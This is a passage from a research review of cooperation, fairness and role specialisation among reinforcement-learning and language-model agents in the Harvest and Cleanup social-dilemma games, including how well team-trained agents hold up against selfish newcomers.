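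An even split is easier to reach with two agents, so the one in Harvest may not carry over to larger groups. In a larger group, one agent can stay idle without greatly reducing how much the group picks, and in the runs that Jaques and colleagues discarded, an idle agent raised the total.

### Putting the split into the reward

The paper's own method changes the objective so that the split matters. Each agent learns from a weighted combination of everyone's future returns,

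$$u = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j R_j^{\,q}\right)^{1/q},$$

where the weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and $q$ controls how much inequality counts. When $q$ is 1, this is a weighted average and only the weights matter. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a geometric mean, which is Nash welfare without the added 1. Negative values put still more emphasis on the agent with the least.

With equal weights, a group of five agents that collect ten apples each scores 10 for any $q$. If two of the agents collect 25 each and the other three collect none, the group still scores 10 when $q$ is 1, but only 5.4 when $q$ is 0.6 and 0.26 when it is 0.2. The paper sets $q$ to 0.6 in Harvest and 0.2 in Cleanup. In both games, each agent gives its own return a weight of 0.3 and its partner's a weight of 0.7.

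The formula uses returns rather than the reward at each step because two agents rarely eat at exactly the same moment. A step-by-step comparison would therefore show inequality almost every time anyone ate an apple.

In Cleanup, this method gave both agents more than team reward did, with the poorer one collecting about 119 apples instead of 5. The uneven split under team reward therefore wasn't needed for a high total, and arose because the learning algorithm had converged on a worse solution.

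Further tests varied the two settings separately. Lowering $q$ in Cleanup made the split more equal but didn't much change how often the agents cleaned. Agents cleaned more when their own return had less weight, but equality collapsed when that weight became very small, much as it did among McKee and colleagues' altruists.

In Harvest, concern for equality did little by itself to raise the total harvest. With five agents, changing $q$ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference to the total, and an extreme value of −10 only partly prevented the decline in the harvest. This fits the SocialJax result, in which agents with a 45-degree target shared equally while stripping the map of apples.

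### Even shares without team reward

A high return and an even split also go together in a test of language models. *OpenSocialJax* compares eight models by putting five copies of the same model into versions of Harvest and Cleanup with hidden rules. In both games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average return and one of the most even splits. In the Harvest version, its agents averaged 13.5 points each, compared with 10.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the other six models.

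These agents had no team reward. Each was told that only its own apples, or the points from them, counted towards its score, and the models weren't trained in the games. The result therefore shows that a group can do better than its rivals without leaving some members behind, but not that summed reward would produce this outcome.

The results rest on only three seeds per game, and even the best teams eventually exhausted the apples in Harvest. The teams with the lowest returns had the most unequal splits, but this could be partly due to chance. When a group collects around 50 apples, random allocation alone would lower the equality score to about 0.86, so small differences between models don't mean much. In Cleanup, GPT-6-Sol's agents shared as evenly as Claude's but collected much less, so an even split doesn't imply a high return.

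### When agents don't earn the same per apple

All these measures use equal returns as the standard, which is reasonable when the agents are interchangeable. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) dropped that standard in *Fairness over Equality*. In their version of Harvest, five agents earn 0.5 for each apple and five earn 1.5, so one agent can behave as well as another and earn a third as much.

They didn't test team reward, but simple arithmetic shows what it would favour. Suppose the group has 100 apples to divide, and agents of the same type share equally:

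| How the group divides 100 apples | Each low earner's return | Each high earner's return | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the high earners | 0 | 30 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Ten to every agent | 5 | 15 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 75 to the low earners, 25 to the high earners | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75 | 1.00 |

Here, the team reward depends on who eats the apples. It is highest when the high earners eat all of them, because each apple adds three times as much to the total when a high earner eats it. For high and low earners to receive equal returns, the low earners would have to eat three-quarters of the apples, and the group's total would be half that maximum.

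Demir and colleagues tested two schemes that compare agents' rewards directly, inequity aversion and SVO, and both went wrong. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under SVO, the low earners learned to target the high earners with their beams. A hit takes an agent out of the game for 25 steps, which narrows the gap in rewards without growing or saving any apples for the low earner.

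Demir and colleagues addressed this by comparing each agent with its own record. Their method keeps a running score of how well the agent has been doing recently, then rescales it so that 0 is the agent's lowest score so far and 1 is its highest. Agents earning 0.5 and 1.5 per apple then look equally well off if both are near their best. The researchers also strengthened the social penalty for agents with more influence on the game, and replaced full access to everyone's rewards with estimates that agents pass on when they meet. With all these changes, the low earners stopped singling out the high earners, returns rose and the harvest lasted longer.

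Because the changes were made together, the improvement can't be credited to the new standard of fairness alone. The standard also has a weakness, because an agent's best score so far depends on the opportunities it has had. An agent that others have kept in a poor corner of the map will have a low best score, so it can look as well off as an agent with a rich patch to itself. To correct for this, the designer would need to know what each agent could have earned with equal access to the apples, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

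## Who does the unpaid work, and do the roles rotate?

In Cleanup, the agents with the fewest apples are usually the ones that clean the river. Mohamed and colleagues recorded how much each agent ate and cleaned, and found this pattern in nearly every kind of group they trained. In groups of five that learned to value each other's rewards, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest collected no apples.

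### Agents that value each other's rewards

Mohamed and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup, Harvest and a third game, Escape Room. Each agent had its own network and learned by independent PPO. In the main experiments, each agent could see the whole map. Some agents received the other agents' true rewards during training, while the rest had to estimate them. The final results come from eight new seeds.

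The benevolent agents in this study come closest to team reward. Each learns from its own reward plus a weighted average of the others' recent rewards:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t + \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j^t, \qquad e_j^t = \gamma\lambda_r\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $e_j^t$ is a running total of agent $j$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less, $\lambda_r$ helps determine how quickly they fade, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the others' rewards.

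The signal has the same form as team reward but is weaker. When another agent eats an apple, agent $i$ gets a small bonus at that step and a shrinking one at each later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonuses total at most about $50\alpha/(n-1)$ apples after discounting. For the agents that received true rewards, the researchers settled on $\alpha = 0.01$ in groups of three and 0.03 in groups of seven, so another agent's apple is worth at most a quarter of one's own in both cases.

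If the weight in groups of five was similar, these agents were closer to reward exchange at a ratio of 0.25 than to full team reward. They would still have had a strong reason to collect apples for themselves, which would make the uneven split more surprising.

### Cleaners and eaters

The table shows five kinds of group in Cleanup, each with five agents. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. If all five agents cleaned equally, the two poorest would do 40% of the cleaning.

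| Agents | Total return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 37 | 5 | – |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 70 | 0 | 96% |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 1,286 ± 141 | 214 | 83 | 89% |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 178 | 96 | – |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 | 252 | 51% |

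Benevolent agents with true rewards collected six times as many apples as selfish ones. The richest ate about a third of those apples and cleaned almost nothing. Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' returns, falls when any agent has very little. It was only 70, although the average return was about 300.

The agents didn't take turns. Each one keeps its identity throughout a run, so if the cleaners and eaters had swapped roles between episodes, their average returns would have evened out. Instead, the poorest agent's return stayed at zero for the whole run.

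Groups of other sizes split the same way. In groups of three, the average returns from richest to poorest were 585, 425 and 0. In groups of seven, four agents got between 541 and 568 each, one got 401 and two got nothing.

The split in the table was less unequal with estimated rewards, but this depended on how the agents used the estimates. The benevolent agents in the table used them to adjust how strongly each action counted in a policy update. When Mohamed and colleagues instead added the estimates to the agents' reward, the group collected 1,512 apples and the poorest agent again got nothing.

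### A group that shares both jobs

In the last group in the table, each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and, by the paper's description, did about a fifth of the cleaning. The 51% figure shows that the poorer agents still cleaned somewhat more than their share.

These agents learn from their own reward minus a penalty for inequality,

$$\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) + \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0),$$

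where $x_j$ measures how well agent $j$ is doing. The first part penalises being behind the others, and the second penalises being ahead. In Cleanup the second part matters most, because an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by leaving the orchard to clean.

The penalty works badly if $x_j$ counts only past apples, because an agent that has just cleaned the river then looks far behind, even though it may soon have apples to eat. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating. The researchers had to use a weak penalty instead, which is probably why that group collected only 964 apples.

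The more successful version adds a look-ahead, which roughly doubled the group's return. Each agent uses its own forecast of future reward to estimate what the others can expect from their positions, and includes that estimate when judging how well they are doing. A cleaner that can expect apples soon then seems less poor, so the others have less reason to stop eating.

The even group collected about 12% less than the benevolent group with true rewards, but the intervals overlap, so the real difference could be close to zero. Sharing the work reduced the harvest far more in groups of seven, where the most even learner collected 1,069 apples, 59% fewer than the benevolent agents' 2,609. The researchers chose that learner's settings for Nash welfare rather than total return, so different settings might have narrowed the gap.

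The even split also depended on seeing the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window and had no memory, the inequity-averse group collected nothing with the look-ahead and 111 apples without it. With true rewards, adding the look-ahead also cut the return from 573 to zero. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the look-ahead's forecast of positions is inaccurate when each agent sees a different part of the map. Under the same restriction, benevolent agents with true rewards collected about 1,900 apples, but the poorest still got none.

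### One harvester, and the same agents at the lever

Harvest has no river to clean, but some agents can still end up with less by leaving apples for others. In groups of seven, benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 apples, about three times as many as selfish groups, but one agent took about 560 of them. The other six averaged about 16 each, fewer than the 30 per agent in a selfish group.

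Nash welfare reflects this, falling from 30 in the selfish groups to 6. But the highest score in Harvest, 42, came from a control group whose agents ignored the others, so a high Nash welfare there doesn't show that agents care about each other. Each agent in that group added a multiple of its own recent reward to its current reward. The group's poorest member collected 31 apples, more than the poorest member of any other kind of group.

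The control group collected 302 ± 64 apples in total, 43% more than plain selfish agents, so part of any improvement over plain PPO could come from changing the scale or timing of an agent's own reward. This weakens the case for the benevolent agents with estimated rewards, which collected 416 ± 86, because the two intervals overlap. The 657 apples collected with true rewards are well beyond what such changes could explain.

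Escape Room makes the unpaid job easier to see. At each step, an agent can stay where it is, go to a door or pull a lever, which costs it 1 point. In a group of five, the door opens if at least three agents pull the lever at the same step, and each agent at the door then earns 10. The best possible total is 17, when two agents earn 10 each and three lose 1 each.

Selfish agents never learn to pull the lever reliably, because pulling it only helps someone else. Benevolent agents with true rewards reached a total of 17 on every seed, but the same three agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode. Rotating the job would have produced the same total.

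### How identical agents end up with different jobs

In these experiments, all agents have the same design and the same kind of objective, but their networks start with different random weights and their early experiences differ by chance. One agent may spend more time at the river and become better at cleaning, while another gets more practice at finding apples. Once the river has enough cleaners, another cleaner adds little, so the agents that are good at collecting apples have less reason to leave the orchard.

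An agent that only cleans stops receiving rewards for apples, so its model of its own reward could become inaccurate about the value of eating one. To prevent this, Mohamed and colleagues stored each agent's past rewarded steps and kept training the model on them.

In the groups where the poorest agent's return stayed near zero, it levelled off within the first two million of five million training steps and never rose after that. This is consistent with small early differences growing into fixed roles, but doesn't prove it.

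Walking time encourages agents to stick to one job for a while. If the trip between the river and the orchard takes 12 steps, an agent that changes jobs every 50 steps spends 24% of its time walking. One that changes every 250 steps spends about 5%, and one that changes only between episodes loses no extra time. Walking time can explain why agents don't switch often, but not why the same agents clean in every episode.

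Permanent roles are easier to explain by how hard it is for one agent to switch alone. Suppose the orchard needs three cleaners and has exactly three. If one leaves to eat, the river gets dirtier and apples eventually stop growing. If an eater starts cleaning, it gives up apples and adds little to the supply. A swap avoids both losses, but the two agents have to change jobs at about the same time, and both have to be competent at their new ones.

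An agent can therefore stay in a role that is poor even by its own training signal. If that signal counts another agent's apple as a quarter of the agent's own, a full-time cleaner in a group that eats 1,530 apples gets about 383. If the group shared 1,353 apples evenly, the same agent would get about 541, half from its own apples and half from the others'. It can't reach that outcome alone, because the eaters would have to start cleaning too.

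### When is an agent lazy?

Under a shared reward, an agent benefits from the others' work whether or not it contributes. Researchers call it the lazy agent problem when an agent stops contributing. Standing still saves a program no effort, so the problem can start as a failure to learn.

Suppose one agent has learned to collect apples while a second still acts largely at random. When the second gets in the first one's way, the group collects less and both agents receive a lower reward. The total recovers when the second stands still, so the learning algorithm reinforces standing still, and the second agent never gets the practice it needs to become useful.

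In the variant that McKee and colleagues describe, the lazy agent neglects its own apples and works for the shared reward, so it may do most of the cleaning, without which the group couldn't eat. An agent that eats but never cleans also adds to the group's total.

Replacing an agent with a figure that stands still can show whether the agent is idle. If the group's total falls, the agent was doing useful work, even if it collected nothing itself. Otherwise, it wasn't contributing.

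*OpenSocialJax* makes a similar distinction by looking at the total amount of cleaning. It first measures how widely a group shares the work, using the effective number of cleaners,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. Five equal cleaners give a score of 5, and a single cleaner gives 1. If two of five agents do 96% of the work, the score can't be higher than about 2.2. For the even group in Mohamed and colleagues' study, the corresponding limit is about 4.8.

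The language models in *OpenSocialJax* played for individual reward, and the effective number of cleaners fell over repeated trials for nearly every model. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B, cleaning and returns stayed high, so the agents that still cleaned did enough for everyone. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. Some agents had written in their notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

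By the same reasoning, the benevolent groups in Cleanup specialised. Two agents did nearly all the cleaning, and they cleaned enough to support the largest harvest in the table.

### For and against permanent cleaners

Fixed roles can be a good plan if the aim is the highest total. Each agent has to learn only one job and spends little time walking, and the benevolent groups collected more than the even ones.

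If the five benevolent agents could pool their unequal harvest of 1,530 apples and divide it equally, each would get 306, compared with 271 in the even group. In groups of seven, each would get 373 instead of 153. On these figures, specialising and then redistributing would give every agent more apples, on average, than sharing the work.

Team reward only counts the eaters' apples in the cleaners' training signal, while redistribution would also give the cleaners a share of those apples. Eaters can't hand over apples in the game, so someone outside it would have to collect and divide them.

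Whether it matters that one agent cleans while others collect the apples depends on who benefits from the rewards. If one designer runs all the agents and wants only the largest total harvest, which agent collects the apples makes little difference. But if each agent works for a different owner, the cleaner's owner gets nothing and has good reason to withdraw the agent unless the others agree to compensate its owner.

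Permanent roles may also fail when the group changes. If every trained group has two cleaners and three eaters, a new group made of one random agent from each of five trained groups would have exactly two cleaners only about 35% of the time. It would have fewer than two about 34% of the time, including about 8% when it would have none. If agents couldn't adjust to their new partners, many new groups would have too few cleaners or too few eaters.

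McKee and colleagues similarly describe shared-reward agents as doing the group's work regardless of who else is present, and regard this as a failure to learn a general policy. Their agents' partners kept changing, so an agent had reason to learn when its help was needed. An agent that always cleans can be efficient among familiar partners but a poor choice for a group that already has enough cleaners.

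Rotation has its own drawbacks, since every agent has to learn both jobs and the group has to coordinate each change. Agents that know both jobs could replace one another if a member left. But an even split of apples doesn't prove that they can, because each agent could be relying on the habits of its four usual partners.

### Attempts at taking turns

Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread the burden of pulling the lever in Escape Room by having each agent keep a running average of every agent's returns from past episodes. If an agent has been ahead of the others, its training signal discounts further gains, such as the reward for exiting again.

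In one version with five inequity-averse agents, every agent had a positive average return, and the worst-off gained 1.27 points per episode instead of losing 1. In all eight seeds, the agents met the researchers' test for a shared role, which requires positive returns for everyone and similar rates of exit. But the group's total fell from 17 to about 13.

The agents shared the cost without learning to take turns. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull in

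$$\binom{5}{3}(0.35)^3(0.65)^2 \approx 18\%$$

of episodes, and that is how often it happened. In the other episodes, the door stayed shut at first or more agents paid than necessary.

In a separate set of runs, giving benevolent agents better records recovered little of the lost reward. Mohamed and colleagues added to each policy's input whether it had been ahead, and tried replacing the agents' private estimates with a single record of the true returns, but neither change gave the agents a way to decide whose turn it was.

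The same idea failed in Cleanup. The researchers tested 24 settings on groups of benevolent agents with estimated rewards, using three seeds. The best setting raised the poorest agent's return from 78 to 86, which is within the variation between seeds. The four strongest settings cut the group's total from 1,551 to between 481 and 830 without helping the poorest agent. No setting did well enough for the researchers to run it on new seeds.

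Agents in Cleanup can take turns cleaning the river. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) gives examples of groups that rotate the job with almost no loss of output. Mohamed and colleagues argue that Cleanup has no role that agents can take in turns, because cleaning is continuous work, but different agents can do that work at different times.

Gallego didn't train agents by reinforcement learning. One language model wrote a program to control ten agents in Cleanup, and a second model repeatedly revised the instructions and tools that the first one used. In some runs, the goal was to maximise the group's total. In others, it was to maximise the return of the worst-off agent. Each shot of the cleaning beam costs 1 point in this version, so a full-time cleaner ends up with a negative return. The table gives averages over two runs per row:

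| Model writing the program | Goal | Group reward per step | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best worst-off return | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highest total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best worst-off return | 2.57 | 179 |

When the goal was the group's total return, the programs assigned some agents to clean permanently. When the goal was the worst-off agent's return, the programs in three of the four runs rotated the cleaners on a schedule based on each agent's number and the current time step. In the fourth, all ten agents switched together between cleaning and eating, depending on how dirty the river was.

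With Gemini, attending to the worst-off agent lowered the total by only about 1%, so a large harvest didn't require permanent cleaners. With Sonnet, the total fell by 18%, which Gallego attributes to the difficulty of programming more complicated coordination.

Unlike most learning agents, these programs could read the full state of the game, followed the same clock, and could not refuse their turns. The experiment shows that rotation can work in Cleanup, but not that agents trained on team reward would discover it.

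### How to tell whether roles can change

To test why trained agents keep their roles, researchers could freeze the policies, then start a cleaner in the orchard and an eater at the river. If both returned to their old jobs, the roles would depend on what each network had learned. If they exchanged jobs, the roles would depend at least partly on where the agents started. An exchange is more likely when all agents share one network.

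Replacing a cleaner with a copy of an eater would be a harder test of whether agents can switch roles. In a flexible group, another agent would start cleaning when the river got dirty, while a group with rigid roles would run out of apples. Researchers would also need to replace an eater with a copy of a cleaner, because a group can also fail by having too many agents at the river.

To detect turn-taking, researchers need each agent's share of the cleaning, both within single episodes and across many. If one agent does most of the cleaning in each episode but the shares even out over many episodes, the agents are rotating between episodes. If the shares are equal within each episode, the agents may be taking turns during it or cleaning at the same time, so researchers also need to know when each agent visits the river. The effective number of cleaners isn't enough to detect turn-taking, because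 it measures how concentrated the work is without identifying who does it.

Mohamed and colleagues measured long-run shares and tried to make agents share the cleaning, and Gallego showed that programmed rotation is feasible. Neither reports swapping trained agents between jobs, so their results don't show whether a cleaner trained on shared reward could become a competent eater, or whether an eater would take over the cleaning.

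## Does the gain survive when a selfish agent joins?

In Harvest, a few selfish newcomers can wipe out the gain from team reward. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of sixteen, and the best team-trained agents collected about 66 apples each, four times as many as selfish ones. When two unfamiliar, greedy agents replaced two members, the remaining members collected about 25 each. With six newcomers they collected 13, less than selfish agents did alongside six newcomers. Free riders hurt team-trained agents even more in Cleanup, but those agents still did better than selfish ones, which collected nothing.

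### What agents don't learn from friendly partners

During training, every partner learns from the same team reward, so an agent loses nothing when a partner eats an apple that the agent left. Chasing a partner away helps only if that partner is about to strip a patch, and partners gradually stop doing that. Training therefore includes few situations in which guarding apples would increase the team reward.

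The policies stop changing after training, so agents that learned to leave apples for their partners also leave them for the newcomer, even though the newcomer's apples don't count towards the group's score.

The effect is easiest to see in a simpler game, a version of the stag hunt in which Leibo and colleagues trained agents. An agent that hunts stag gets 4 if its partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 2. With one learning algorithm, team-trained agents earned 41.6 each in training, compared with 29.5 for selfish agents. The researchers then placed single agents among seven strangers that mostly hunted hare. The selfish agents still earned 26.4, but the team-trained ones earned only 2.4 because they had learned only to cooperate and kept hunting stag with partners that didn't join them.

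### One defector in Harvest

The Schelling diagrams in SocialJax also test mixed groups, because Guo and colleagues put team-trained cooperators together with selfish defectors.

On the open Harvest map, a single defector severely reduced the returns of the other six agents. It ate the last apples in a patch, which the cooperators had left so the patch could recover. In the earlier five-cell example, an agent that eats the three standing apples gains three apples but ends a supply of about 50 apples per 1,000 steps.

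The cooperators also made their own position worse by holding back. They had learned to leave more apples in each patch, so they tended to pick even fewer as the defector thinned the patches. That would have made sense if the others had done the same, but here it left the remaining apples to the defector.

On the Closed map, it took more than one defector to do severe damage. After a lone defector empties one of the two rooms, it has to find the entrance to the other, and until it gets in, the agents there can keep harvesting. Walls therefore give some protection even when no agent has learned to guard a door.

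### The Cleanup diagram, point by point

In Cleanup, the minimum of three cooperators for apples to grow largely determines the shape of the Schelling diagram. The table follows one of the seven agents as the number of cooperators among the other six rises:

| Other agents that cooperate | If this agent defects | If this agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apples | One cooperator, no apples |
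| 1 | No apples | Two cooperators, no apples |
| 2 | No apples | Three cooperators, and apples start to grow |
| 3 | Apples grow, and it can eat without cleaning | Four cooperators and a cleaner river |
| 4 or 5 | More apples, still without cleaning | Five or six cooperators |
| 6 | It eats while the others keep the river clean | All seven cooperate |

With fewer than two other cooperators, an agent earns practically nothing whether it cooperates or defects. With exactly two, its choice decides whether any apples grow. With more, the river stays clean enough without its help, and Guo and colleagues find that a defector earns more than a cooperator once enough of the others cooperate. The threshold of three cleaners alone doesn't show exactly where the two payoff curves cross, because a fourth cleaner may still add a good deal to the harvest.

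The SocialJax training results give rough heights for two of the points, since seven defectors collect nothing and seven cooperators collect about 139 apples each. If one of the seven cooperators switched to defecting, it would earn more than 139 apples, and the other six would have to do its share of the cleaning.

In Cleanup, a group of seven needed at least three cooperators to keep the orchard producing, so it could tolerate up to four defectors. In Harvest, one defector was enough to do severe damage, because defectors there destroy the stock from which new apples grow. A defector in Cleanup eats apples without cleaning, but picking an apple doesn't slow regrowth, so the damage stays limited as long as the others keep the river clean.

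The Cleanup defectors may have had little practice at picking apples, since selfish groups collect none by the end of training. A defector that had learned to live off cooperators would probably take more.

### Greedy newcomers in Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests agents by grouping them with bots that its designers trained and kept out of the agents' training games. The score is the average return of the tested agents, excluding the bots. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with each of three algorithms (A3C, OPRE and V-MPO), once on individual reward and once on the group's average reward.

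On the open Harvest map, the newcomers harvested greedily and often fired their beams at other agents. The table gives the average number of apples per tested agent:

| Algorithm and reward | 16 familiar agents | 14, with 2 newcomers | 10, with 6 newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, individual | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, team | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, individual | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE, team | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
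| V-MPO, individual | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, team | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the figures could easily change in a repeat, but the pattern is the same for all three algorithms. Team-trained agents are far ahead of selfish agents when there are no newcomers, level or moderately ahead with two newcomers, and behind with six. Selfish agents lose almost nothing when newcomers join because they had already stripped the map.

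The newcomers seem to cause the drop, not merely the reshuffling of the group. When Leibo and colleagues filled all sixteen places with copies of one trained agent in another test, the team-trained V-MPO agents averaged 65.9 apples, almost the same as in training.

The agents' trust may not be to blame. Agents that move at random also leave apples standing, because they are bad at finding them. These agents averaged 30.0 apples on their own and 10.1 with two newcomers, a loss of 66%, compared with 63% for team-trained V-MPO agents. A greedy newcomer seems to hurt any group that leaves apples on the map, whatever the reason. To keep the apples, a group would have to drive the newcomers off, which it can do with the beam.

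On Melting Pot's Closed map, selfish agents did better than team-trained ones before any strangers joined (with V-MPO, 99.4 against 26.1), so team training produced no gain that strangers could reduce. This contradicts the SocialJax result for the map of the same name, but the layouts differ. Selfish agents in Melting Pot may also have learned to guard a room, which would give them a reason to harvest it slowly.

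On Partnership, team-trained V-MPO agents had an average return of 45.3 in training and 52.1 with six greedy newcomers. Their return fell to 12.5 when half the group consisted of bots designed to be good partners, which guard one entrance to a room and pick only on their own side. Perhaps those bots were better at holding the rooms and kept the team-trained agents out. A newcomer's effect evidently depends on how it uses the map as well as how greedy it is.

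### Free riders and helpers in Cleanup

The Cleanup tests used several kinds of stranger. These are the average returns per tested agent for V-MPO:

| Who plays | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| The seven agents that trained together | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Seven copies of one trained agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Four trained agents and three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Six trained agents and one bot that cleans if another agent does | 65.8 | 250.5 |
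| Three trained agents and four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |

With three free riders, which never clean, team-trained agents lost 85% of their return but were still the only ones to collect anything. Selfish agents ended with nothing, even when Leibo and colleagues trained them with the free riders present. An individual reward gave them no workable incentive to clean for three others that wouldn't.

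The free riders may not have caused the whole loss. When seven copies of a single team-trained agent played together, the average return fell to 13.5. The agents had apparently learned different jobs, so a group of copies had too many agents doing the same one. The free-rider test has a similar problem because it fills the four places by drawing at random from the seven trained agents. If two of the seven were cleaners, it would pick fewer than two cleaners about 68% of the time, and one cleaner usually can't keep the river clean enough.

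The tested agents' returns also leave out the apples the free riders collected. If the free riders took most of the apples, the group as a whole may have lost much less than 85%.

Team-trained agents did better than in training in the last two tests in the table, where the strangers did some of the cleaning. But help with the cleaning didn't always raise their returns. With four bots that alternated between cleaning and eating, they averaged returns of 185.1 when the bots cleaned first and 159.3 when the bots ate first. They also didn't make full use of very helpful strangers. With four bots that did nearly all the cleaning, the best choice was to eat, and an agent trained in that situation collected 722.6 apples, twice as many as the team-trained agents.

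A year later, Agapiou and colleagues ran a larger set of tests, with three training runs per game. Averaged over all the games, team-trained agents again did worse than selfish agents when playing with strangers. But they had the best average scores in Cleanup and on the Open and Partnership maps of Harvest, and in Cleanup they were the only agents to do significantly better than random ones. Those averages cover both greedy and helpful strangers, so they don't rule out a loss to six greedy newcomers on the open map.

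Agapiou and colleagues also warn that some of their scores look too high. They scale returns so that random play usually scores 0 and an agent trained on the test itself usually scores 1. In the Cleanup test with free riders, the agent trained on the test did no better than random play, so a team could score well while collecting very few apples. This is a good reason to prefer raw returns.

### When the group takes advantage of the stranger

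Exploitation can also happen in the opposite direction. In a 2023 contest, the organisers tested agents submitted by teams with unfamiliar bots in four Melting Pot games, including Cleanup but not Harvest. They counted only the submitted agents' returns towards the score.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a Cleanup test with a bot that would clean if one of the submitted agents started cleaning. The submitted agents first lined up at certain places on the map, which let them recognise each other. They then got the bot to start cleaning and switched to eating apples.

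This didn't necessarily harm the bot, since no agent can eat unless some agent cleans, and the organisers contrast it with another case in which coordination within a group did lead to an antisocial outcome. But the submitted agents benefited from the bot's work. Agents that coordinate within a group don't necessarily treat outsiders as members.

One of the top six teams, Marlshmallows, used hand-written rules that closely resemble this behaviour. Its agents lined up along the west wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners. A cleaner left for the orchard after seeing no dirt for 20 steps or after seeing enough other players in the water. It went back to cleaning after seeing no apples for three steps. These hand-written rules let the agents adjust to a stranger that cleaned.

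In Leibo and colleagues' tests, by contrast, unfamiliar bots usually did better with team-trained agents than with selfish ones, and they earned more on average across the games. The researchers measured this only when there were at least as many bots as tested agents. The team-trained agents had never met an outsider before the tests, so they had no chance to learn to treat outsiders differently from partners.

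### Training with outsiders

If inexperience is the problem, the natural remedy is to include some selfish agents in training and leave their apples out of the team reward. Similarly, Leibo and colleagues propose agents that share rewards within their own group and train directly in the test situations.

Another contest team, rookie, tried a version of this in Cleanup. It trained its agents with value decomposition, added a selfish player to the training games, and penalised agents for idling in open spaces, in an empty orchard or by a clean river. The team reported that the added players improved its agents' performance, but it gave no comparison that separates their effect from that of the penalties.

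Training with outsiders might work less well as a remedy in Harvest. If an outsider will strip a patch anyway, a team rewarded only for its own apples gets more by eating that patch first. The training could then teach the whole group to strip the map, unless the agents also learned to drive the outsider away. A group that learns to defend itself may also learn to exploit harmless strangers, because its reward doesn't penalize this.

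Not all later tests with unfamiliar partners address this problem. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six Melting Pot games, including Cleanup, and trains agents on five before testing them on the sixth. The agents therefore have to adapt to an unfamiliar game rather than to a selfish newcomer in a familiar one.

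### When no stranger can join

A designer who trains and deploys every agent may never face a selfish newcomer. If none can join, the training score is the relevant one, and poor results with selfish agents are little reason to reject a method that collects six times as much.

This holds only if outsiders can't reach the apples, no one else retrains or replaces a member, and the agents keep working properly. On the open Harvest map, a faulty agent that strips patches does the same damage as a selfish one. In Cleanup, the designer must also deploy the same mix of agents that trained together, as the test with seven copies shows.

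Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, and the proportion could change overnight if a competitor recalled its vehicles. The company therefore needs agents that do well among unfamiliar agents, even if they already do well among themselves.

If each agent has a different owner, one owner could swap in a selfish policy, and the incentive to do so differs between the two games. On SocialJax's open Harvest map, an agent gets more reward by cooperating as long as all the others cooperate, so an owner would gain nothing by switching to one of the selfish policies from the diagrams. Once some agents defect, however, the others do better to defect too, so one selfish agent could start a collapse. In Cleanup, an owner gains by defecting while the others cooperate, unless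 only two others are left to clean, because the apples would then stop growing.
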